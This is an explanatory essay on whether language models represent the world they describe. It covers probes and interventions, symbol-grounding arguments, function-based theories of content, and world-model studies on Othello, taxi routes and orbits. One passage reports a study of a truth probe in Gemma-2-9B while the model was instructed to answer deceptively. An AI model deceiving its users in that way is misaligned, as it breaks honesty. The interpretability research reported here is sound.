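# Do Language Models Represent the Reality They Describe? Truth-Tracking and Rewarded Coherence

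## What would count as an inner representation of reality?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They usually answer questions about geography, medicine and law well, but occasionally state something false in the same assured tone. Nearly all their information comes from text that people wrote. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether anything inside such a model represents the world the text describes, or whether the model only reproduces patterns of wording. This matters in practice because a false answer can be repaired by drawing out the right one only if the model already holds it.

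Neither side of that argument can prove its case without defining an inner representation and explaining how to detect one. Both require some background on how language models work.

### How a language model is built and trained

Software cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's list using the lists of other tokens in the passage. The list that a model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the numbers for "it" come to carry information about "class" as they pass through the layers. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every token in its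 vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

What the layers compute depends on the model's weights, millions or billions of adjustable numbers that are set during training. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may produce more questions instead of an answer.

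Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example conversations, then with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as described in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), people compare answers and mark the better one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that this network scores highly. Other rewards, called verifiable rewards, come from a program that checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code.

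Leading companies publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI has documented the whole process for one of its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters that was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, then trained in two shorter stages of 100 billion tokens each. Post-training then used worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and verifiable rewards. Pretraining and the two shorter stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips, and post-training took about nine days.

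Pretraining optimizes a language model to predict the next word, but that goal doesn't describe what the finished system contains. The common claim that a language model only predicts the next word confuses the two, a mistake Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The claim also leaves out post-training, which optimizes for something else and has lately mattered more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Even pretraining leaves open how a network makes its predictions. For example, it favours a network that gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but a network that had memorized the phrase and one that kept track of whether the subject is singular or plural would both score well on this sentence.

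A perfect score does not show that a system has a rich inner model, either. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table, and that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game.

The training goal still matters. It plausibly limits what a network can learn, and sceptics are right that researchers can often trace a surprising ability back to something in the training data. But knowing the training goal isn't enough to tell what a particular network has learned; someone has to examine the network itself.

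### Fluency, coherence, calibration and truth

The sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is fluent, meaning well-formed and likely as text. Sydney is the country's largest city, writers mention it often, and many people believe it is the capital. The sentence is false, because the capital is Canberra, but the wording alone doesn't show this.

A false sentence can be part of a coherent paragraph. Suppose a paragraph begins "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and goes on to say that parliament meets beside the harbour, that foreign ambassadors live in the eastern suburbs, and that a civil servant who moves from Canberra to Sydney is moving to the seat of government. These statements support one another, but all of them are false. Changing the first sentence to "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would make the paragraph more accurate but less coherent.

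Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right, so it describes a batch of answers rather than any single one. Suppose a model answers a hundred questions about capital cities, with 70% confidence in each answer, and gets seventy right. It is perfectly calibrated on that batch, even though its thirty wrong answers may include "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. The facts affect calibration only through the total number of correct answers. A model that knows very little can therefore have excellent calibration if its confidence is correspondingly low.

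Whether the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true depends only on where Australia has its capital, not on the surrounding text. If we replace "Canberra" with "Sydney", the sentence becomes false, but its likelihood as text probably changes too. An inner state that separates the two sentences might be responding to either difference, which makes it hard to identify an inner signal of truth.

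### Looking inside

Researchers usually look for an inner representation with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of a sentence from the model's activations. To make one, a researcher collects sentences with known labels, such as true or false, runs each through the model, and records the activation at a chosen layer. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation by its own coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. Training finds the coefficients that best fit the labels. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences left out of training, because a classifier with hundreds of coefficients can fit almost any small set of labels by chance.

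Another reason probes have to be simple, which Li and colleagues stress, is that a powerful enough classifier could work out the property by itself from whatever information about the sentence remains in the activation. Its success would then reveal little about the language model.

Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so even a probe with an excellent AUROC needs a cutoff score before it can label sentences true or false.

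A probe finds a correlation, so researchers intervene to test whether the model relies on the information the probe detects. They change an activation partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run, and check whether the output changes as predicted. They may erase the direction along which the probe separates its two classes, or steer the model by pushing the activation along that direction.

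### Information and use

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked when a state of a brain or a machine represents something, and Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned their answers into tests for language models. The two main conditions are the information condition, which requires that the state vary with the thing it supposedly represents, and the use condition, which requires that the system rely on that information to do its task. Theories differ over what else gives an inner state its content, but according to Millière and Buckner's survey, the main naturalistic ones share these two conditions.

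Information has an exact form. Let Z be the property, here whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and let h be the activation. The mutual information between them is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

the uncertainty about Z at the start minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows h. A probe's expected loss on new sentences can never fall below H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees a high mutual information. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. The guarantee runs one way only. When a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that this probe cannot pick up.

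Networks can easily meet the information condition, even for properties their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks of an older type to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They filtered the training data so that every sentence had a singular subject, which meant that number could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the subject's number from the networks' activations with about 79% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well on networks trained on unfiltered data. The filter was imperfect (it matched the standard labels for subject number about 88% of the time), so some plural subjects remained. But in artificial data, networks also encoded a property that varied at random with respect to the task.

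Much of the information was already in the input. The networks started from ready-made word vectors, which already encode a lot about each word, and in a separate comparison, probe accuracy fell sharply when the vectors began as random numbers. Li and colleagues generalize from cases like this that a network has learned a model of something only if an equally simple probe could not have read it directly from the input. They note that counts of which words occur together already roughly indicate which capital goes with which country.

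A probe's success doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, using BERT, an early language model that predicts hidden words instead of next ones. They trained a linear probe for grammatical number, deleted the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could find number. BERT then got worse at choosing between "goes" and "go" in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", which is good evidence that it had been using the deleted information. The experiment also shows how easily a probe can mislead, because BERT stores number differently for nouns and verbs. Deleting the directions found for verbs from the subject noun's activations did not hurt agreement, so a researcher who ran only that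 test might have concluded that BERT doesn't use the noun's number.

An intervention must also leave the model's other information unchanged. Harding's example is "The man with the children ___ at us", where a model should prefer "waves" to "wave". An experimenter might erase number and find that the preference disappears. But if the erasure also scrambled the model's record of which noun the verb belongs to, the result doesn't show that the model was using number. Harding therefore requires probes for every other property to give the same readings before and after the intervention. No experiment can check every other property, so in practice researchers can only approximate this standard.

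Harding adds the condition that the state can be wrong. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe reads "plural" from the activation, and pushing the activation toward "singular" corrects the verb, then the model probably erred because it misrepresented the subject's number. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and should not be a test for whether something is a representation. Either way, the possibility of error matters, because a model that wrongly writes "Sydney" may represent the wrong city, or may represent the right one and fail to use it, and the output is the same in both cases.

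Work on newer models has found the same gap between what a probe detects and what the model uses, including for truth. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small Google model, when the model was told to answer deceptively. They broke the activations into thousands of component features, then ranked the features by how much they contribute to the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Over five runs, removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped an average of 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for features that mattered mainly to the probe and 1% for random ones. The difference is modest, and the study covers one model. *Capacity, Responsiveness and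 Alignment* (2026) found that restricting probes to directions that strongly affect the output lowered their median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4% and substantially improved steering. Much of what an ordinary probe detects therefore has little to do with what the model writes.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors on medical questions, probes could detect a failure that steering did not correct. But 88% of the signal used for steering overlapped with what the model needed for the task, and erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The steering may have been too imprecise to correct the failure, so the result doesn't show that the model ignores the signal.

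Grammatical number is in one respect an easy case, because it is a property of words, and words are a model's input. A fact about a country, such as which city is Australia's capital, reaches a model trained on text only through what people wrote.

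## Can a system trained on text be about the world at all?

Some philosophers and linguists think that a model trained only on text cannot be about the world. Their argument goes back to a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 about an older kind of AI program, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Harnad imagined a learner that knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary, written in Chinese, to learn from. It can look up one string of characters and then look up the string that defines it, but it never connects the characters to the things they stand for.

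Chinese characters mean something to a person who reads Chinese. Harnad's symbol grounding problem is how such symbols could have intrinsic meaning for a machine, meaning that doesn't depend on a person interpreting them. Language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that they face the same problem, because their vectors are computed from text and used to produce more text.

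In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that language models don't understand the text they produce. Williams (2025) retells it in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Two English speakers, trapped on separate desert islands, send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A super-intelligent octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable and gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the cable and starts answering one of the speakers itself, with replies that resemble what the other speaker would have sent. But the octopus has no way of connecting the signal for "coconut" with coconuts, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what its own messages mean.

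Their argument has three premises:

1. A model trained on text receives only form, meaning strings of marks and the patterns in which they occur.
2. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside them. (For Bender and Koller, this is what a speaker intends to communicate.)
3. A learner cannot work out that relation from forms alone.

It follows that a model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, however well it predicts them. Sceptics often go further and say that the words a model writes don't refer to anything, or that nothing inside the model represents anything except text. Those are separate claims. Certain neurons in the visual cortex represent edges, for example, though no one thinks they understand what an edge is. The claim about what the model represents internally matters most here.

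### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, deny that a model receives only form. They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Ants at a picnic might happen to trace it in the sand, or a friend, Luke, who is taking a logic class, might text it. The ants' pattern is not about anyone, but Luke's message is a false claim about the mathematician Peano, since Gödel proved the result.

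Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano before he read this one false claim. His only substantial belief about Peano is wrong and fits Gödel instead. Yet he still refers to Peano, because otherwise his message wouldn't be a mistake about Peano. So Luke's knowledge and experience can't be what connects the name to the man. Mandelkern and Linzen, following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, say the connection lies in the history of the name, which passed from speaker to speaker in a chain that began with Peano. Putnam added that speakers defer to experts. If someone who can't tell elms from beeches points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they have said something false, because their word "beech" still means what it means to people who know trees.

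A model's training text has the same sort of history. If a model reads that sentence about Peano and later repeats it, its word "Peano" comes from the same chain as Luke's, even if the model has no information about the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that reference depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants don't, and that the model's isolation isn't the obstacle. They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer.

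Kripke's own theory gives a reason to doubt this. He held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, and it isn't clear that a language model can intend anything. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding, because children refer to things without thinking about speech communities. They leave open whether a model could have even this minimal intention. According to Millière and Buckner's survey, Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because engineers built it to continue past usage, and Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough without any intention.

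If repeating a word is enough to refer, then even very simple programs can produce words that refer. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, accept that a crude program that copies long passages from its source text produces meaningful words, because its copies descend from meaningful originals. But models can apparently also coin names, for instance for parts of a picture they have drawn in text characters. Copying can't explain how these names refer, because no chain of earlier uses in the training data leads back to a thing that did not exist before. Lederman and Mahowald suggest crediting models with intentions where that best explains such behaviour.

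Inherited reference would explain why "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false rather than meaningless when a model writes it. But a photocopier can reproduce the same sentence with the same history, and nothing inside a photocopier represents Australia. The theory is about words, so it doesn't settle whether a model's inner states represent the world.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject a different premise, that meaning is a relation to something outside language. As Millière and Buckner report their argument, the phrase "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and it is hard to point to what "justice" refers to. These expressions get their meaning from their place in a web of related concepts. For example, someone who understands "perpetual motion machine" can infer that such a machine would run forever without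 fuel. People use these connections whenever they write, so a model could learn them from text.

An old objection is that the theory makes meaning too unstable. If each concept's meaning depends on its connections to all the others, changing any connection could change the meaning of every concept, and two people who disagree about anything might never mean quite the same thing by a word.

Truth is a bigger problem. In another of Putnam's thought experiments, a planet called Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both draw the same inferences from the word "water", so it has the same conceptual role. But it refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, so a sentence about what water is made of could be true on one planet and false on the other. The invented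 paragraph about Sydney has a similar defect, because it is coherent even though Sydney isn't the capital.

The philosopher Ned Block, who developed the theory, avoided some of this trouble by including perception and action in a concept's role, but a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. It also isn't clear that learning which words tend to follow others amounts to learning which claims imply others. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a role may be the whole meaning of a word like "and", which, unlike "Canberra", doesn't stand for anything in the world.

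### Structures that match the world

One can also accept that meaning depends on things outside the text and still hold that a learner can get some information about them from form. Text contains many patterns that come from the world. People tend to narrate events in the order they happened, and they mention related things together. A system that learned these patterns well might develop an internal structure that matches part of the world, as a map matches a city.

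The match has a precise definition. Let f pair each inner state with a thing in the world, let R be a relation between inner states, and let S be a relation between things. The two structures correspond if, for any inner states a and b,

R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

R and S can be different relations. Rats have brain cells that each become active in a particular place, and cells for adjacent places strongly excite one another. Here R is excitation and S is adjacency. In several models of how rats plan a route, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal without the rat having to move.

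Correspondences alone prove very little about representation, because they are everywhere. In Williams's example, the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but the frog's brain doesn't represent the asteroids. Williams therefore adopts the philosopher Nicholas Shea's condition that the system must exploit the correspondence. The system's processing has to respond to the relations among its internal states, and its success at its task has to depend on how closely those relations match the relations in the world. The frog's correspondence with the asteroids fails this condition because the asteroids' positions make no difference to whether the frog eats.

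Some evidence suggests that language models respond to relations between their activations. In an experiment that Williams discusses, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how models name capital cities and found a vector that changed an answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw" when added to the activation at certain layers. Adding the same vector while the model was processing another country often made the model more likely to answer with that country's capital, though it had no effect 37% of the time.

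It is harder to show that a model succeeds because its inner structure matches the world, since that structure might only match the text. For example, activations for colour words roughly mirror the similarities between colours, but the way people use those words may mirror these similarities too. Williams proposes looking at cases where word statistics differ from the facts. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with its capital, "Abuja". An experimenter could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. The nearest experiment Williams found, on models' knowledge of where cities are, tested only the match with the world.

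Even a complete version of this experiment needs a standard for better performance. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital has done badly if its task is to name capitals, but perhaps not if its task is to predict what people write.

### The frog, the fly and the bee

Any theory of representation needs a standard of this kind, because it must be possible for a representation to be wrong. Philosophers usually illustrate this with a frog. Flies normally cause the brain state that makes the frog snap, but occasionally a bee does. We want to say that the frog has then mistaken a bee for a fly. But if the state simply represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee", and it was correct both times. No error would be possible, because anything that triggered the state would be among the things it represents.

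The usual solution, as Millière and Buckner explain, is to ask what the state is for. A heart makes noise and pumps blood, but its function is to pump blood, because pumping kept earlier animals alive and so explains why hearts still exist. Frogs still snap at small dark flying things because most of those things were flies, which fed earlier frogs. The function of the brain state behind the snapping is therefore to detect flies, and the state is in error when a bee triggers it. Learning can give a state a function just as evolution can, if the learner keeps the state because of what it does.

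For a language model, the relevant history is its training, and Williams uses an imaginary case to show that whether an answer is correct depends on what the training rewards. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a short while hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained before the move still answers "Warsaw". That answer is correct if the model's function is to predict what people write, because people still write "Warsaw", but it has been wrong since the day of the move if the model's function is to answer questions about geography.

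### What training selects for

The philosopher Patrick Butlin doubts that next-token prediction can give a model's inner states any function that concerns the world. Williams points out that pretraining does nothing to discourage a false continuation when it is the most likely one. It seems to follow that a base model's states can be wrong about text but never about things in the world, such as Poland.

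Coelho Mollo and Millière think training can do more than this. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for an inner state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing through a suitable causal connection, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

To meet the first condition, they rely on the people who wrote the training text. Most people know of enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts about it are still about uranium. On this view, a model is connected to uranium in the same way, through the people who wrote about it. Williams is less sure, because people constantly write about things that are absent, imaginary or false, so the appearance of a word is often a poor sign that the thing is there. But human testimony has the same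 weakness, and people still learn from it.

Butlin's doubt concerns the second condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a model's immediate function is to predict the next token, but that it may acquire further functions by doing so. Their main argument appeals to training on human preferences. If the judges who compare a model's answers always choose the more truthful one, an inner state that carries information about which city is Poland's capital will help the model produce answers that the judges choose. Training will therefore tend to preserve that state because of the information it carries. The state has then acquired a function in much the same way as the frog's fly detector did, and it can misrepresent which city is the capital.

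They claim that preference training can select inner states for carrying information about the world, to the extent that factual accuracy is an explicit criterion in the preferences, and at least in the subjects where the training emphasized it. They don't claim that such training makes a model accurate or that the model understands anything. A model that often makes things up can still have states with this function, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. The argument also depends on the judges rewarding truth and not merely what looks true to them. Whether they do depends on how developers run the training.

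The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that post-training, a fairly marginal procedure, should decide whether a model's states are about anything, when pretraining already produces most of what is impressive about models. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is different from having meaningful inner states, which even many simple animals have. Post-training has also become less marginal since Grindrod wrote in 2024.

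They argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. Any situation can be described in many ways, so a network that keeps track of the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorizes wordings. Their best example is a small network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, which developed an internal record of the board and used it to predict moves. They expect this only in limited domains, since most text is much messier than a game with fixed rules. Williams suggests that, to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, a base model might start from the real capitals and then work out which mistakes that person would make. The model would still be predicting text, but one step would depend on having the capitals right.

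If content depends on history, two identical networks can differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a new network whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained model. The two networks would respond identically to every prompt, and researchers could not tell them apart with any probe or intervention. Yet on this theory the untrained one represents nothing, because nothing selected its states. This difference is irrelevant to predicting whether the next answer will be correct, but it matters for determining what the model's states are supposed to track, and so which of its answers come from a misrepresentation.

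### Images, robots and tools

Many current models process images as well as text, and many can search the web or run code. These abilities may not solve the problem. Harnad proposed grounding symbols by connecting them to the senses, but Coelho Mollo and Millière object that connecting a word to an image only connects one representation to another, and doesn't explain how the image comes to be about anything. Their example is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Its training rewards only correct matches, so it is doubtful that its states have any other function.

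A robot body doesn't automatically help either. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into simple steps, which a robot then carries out. The language model's weights stay the same whether the robot succeeds or fails, so the robot's experience gives the model's states no new function. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for being about the world, because a text-only model can acquire such functions through preference training, while CLIP and SayCan gain none from their images or their body. They still think both can be useful. Newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language and movements together, and training keeps some of their inner states because they help the robot act successfully, which gives those states a function that concerns physical things.

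With web search, a model could look up Poland's capital after the move and answer "Kraków" without retraining. But search doesn't solve the grounding problem, for the same reason the dictionary doesn't. Web pages and databases consist of more representations, and we still have to explain how those are about the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that only a direct link between a representation and the thing it stands for would be a solution, but thinks the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

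Tools also make it harder to say what the content belongs to. In a later post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it belongs to the language model, to the whole system of model, memory and tools, or to a series of actions over time. They leave the question open. They also warn that a model's states may not represent what people expect. Training preserves whatever information helps with prediction or reward, and this information need not divide the world as human concepts do. A state that looks like a representation of capital cities might track something people have no word for.

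## Do models build a model of the world behind the text?

Researchers can most easily find out what a network's inner states track when they already know everything the states could track. A board game has a fixed set of squares and exact rules, and a short program can work out the position from the list of moves. Several groups have therefore trained small networks, built like language models, only on records of a game or of trips through a city. They then searched the activations for representations of the board or the streets.

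The term "world model" is used in different senses. In the weakest sense, it is a static map, made up of internal states that represent the current situation and that the network uses. A more demanding sense also requires consistency, so the network must always make the same predictions from two records that lead to the same situation. In the most demanding sense, a world model is a simulator that can work out the result of an action before anyone takes it, which is what planning requires.

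### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The colour of a disc can therefore depend on moves made all over the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote each Othello game as a list of squares, such as "C5" or "F4", and trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next square in the list. The network was never given the rules or a picture of the board. Each square's name was one of 60 tokens, and nothing indicated which squares are neighbours. After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained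 network. Memorization can't explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that open with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time in games that were new to it.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes with one extra layer of computation got only 1.7% wrong when reading from the network's best layer. The same kind of probe still got about 25% wrong on an untrained network, so the extra layer alone didn't explain the low error.

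To test whether the network used this inner board, the researchers edited it. If E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the activations until the probe read "black" for E6, then let the remaining layers run, repeating the edit at each layer so that later computation would not reverse it. If the network relies on the inner board, its predictions should now fit a board with a black disc on E6, where different moves are legal. The researchers counted the moves that the predictions wrongly included or left out. Over 1,000 test positions, the edited network made an average of 0.12 errors, while the unedited network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board. The edit worked just as well (0.06 errors) for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have learned the right moves for those boards from examples.

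Linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained them to classify discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. This makes sense, because the legal moves depend on whose turn it is. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier, more complicated edits had. The network did represent the board, but in terms of the current player and the opponent rather than black and white.

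Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to larger models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### One board or many local rules?

These results could also come from a network that never combines what it computes into a single board. Whether a square is a legal move depends only on the lines of discs that run out from it, so the network could use many local rules, each covering one pattern of nearby discs. Probes might then read most squares correctly even though no step of the computation used the whole position.

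Nanda and colleagues found some evidence that the network also uses shortcuts. From about the thirtieth move, the middle of the game, it often computed the complete list of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it can't have derived those moves from the complete board. The researchers suggest that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the inner board still changed the network's late-game predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

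A high rate of legal moves doesn't show that a model represents the board either. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

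Their own tests use longer continuations. If two lists of moves lead to the same position, the same moves can follow both, so the network should accept the same continuations after each, which they call compression. If the lists lead to different positions, some continuation is legal after only one of them, and the network should distinguish them. Othello-GPT did well on both tests when trained on games of random moves. A version trained on championship games failed them, and usually did not treat two openings that led to the same board as equivalent. When the researchers forced unexpected moves on both versions, the one trained on random games continued to play almost perfectly and the other failed immediately.

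The championship version trained on far fewer games, about 110,000, and expert players avoid most legal moves, so its training data covered only a small part of what can happen in Othello. The same architecture can learn a consistent or an inconsistent representation of the board, depending on its training data.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some variation to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes. All three chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and the first network produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

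The networks did far worse on the compression test, scoring 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 out of 1. The researchers drew the map implied by the third network's routes, using real streets wherever possible, and had to add streets that pointed the wrong way and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors can't explain this, because adding them to correct routes at the same rate produced a much cleaner map. The networks also handled detours badly. Replacing 1% of the first network's turns with its least preferred legal turn cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

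A later study looked inside the third network and reached a different conclusion. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could read the taxi's position from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Given an intersection and a turn, a linear probe found the correct next intersection 89% of the time. To test whether the network uses the encoded position, the researchers changed it in 200 test scenes from one intersection beside the destination to another, from which a different turn would reach the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections and never when they made no edit.

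According to Beckmann and colleagues, this network has a good map but goes wrong because it loses track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in activations of only 1,600 numbers. Normally the signal for the current intersection is much stronger than the others. Late in a long trip, with the destination still far away, that signal weakens, and the network may choose a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at the current one. Training rarely covered such trips. Training routes started nine moves from the destination, while the trips used to make the strange map had a median distance of 32.

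This also changes what the compression test shows. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, and the network had the correct position for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors arose later, when the continuations led into the long trips on which the network loses track of the taxi's position. Strengthening the correct position signal throughout raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

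The result is strong evidence of a map only in the network trained on random wandering. In the other two, the position was readable at that accuracy for 13% and 17% of intersections, so the original verdict seems right for them. The verdict also holds for the network trained on random wandering under Vafa and colleagues' definition, which says that a network has a world model if it produces only routes that the real streets allow. But anyone who wants to fix the network still needs to know whether it has a map, because strengthening the map's signal can't help if there is no map.

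A network's design also affects its performance. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that in networks retrained on the taxi task, adding layers helped substantially, while making the activation vectors longer hardly helped.

### Orbits without gravity

Physics offers a harder test, because good predictions can come from a pattern without the law that explains it. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits, and it predicted planets' positions accurately even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as

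F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had represented forces all along should have needed few examples. Instead, its predictions were poor, and the formulas that best fitted them were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

The researchers conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. More data of the same kind might not help, since *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the training set already contained as many as 20 billion tokens. A plausible reason for the rules of thumb is that the task didn't require the network to work out forces. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every orbit was a simple ellipse, and a network could do very well by continuing ellipses accurately.

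Vafa and colleagues applied the same method to Othello. After further training on small new tasks, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. This doesn't necessarily count against an inner board, because Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network that has a good map. The directions that network uses to represent intersections with the same legal turns lie close together. This makes the network more robust, since mistaking one such intersection for another still leads to a legal turn.

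### Situations described in a prompt

The problem is more open for large language models, because a prompt can describe a situation that appears nowhere in their training data. Vafa and colleagues tested this in 2024 with puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4, then a leading model, solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But it scored only 0.21 on the compression test, because it often accepted different further clues after two lists of clues that left exactly the same seatings possible.

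Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, examined models' activations during an even simpler task. Their prompts assigned a task to each of several items, added distracting words, and asked for the task of one item. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, gave the wrong answer on 272 of 400 prompts with six items. A probe found the right task in the model's activations on 225 of those 272 errors, while guessing among the six would have been right on about 45. Pushing the activations toward the probe's answer raised the model's accuracy from 32% to 75%. This suggests that the model often had a usable record of the situation when it answered incorrectly.

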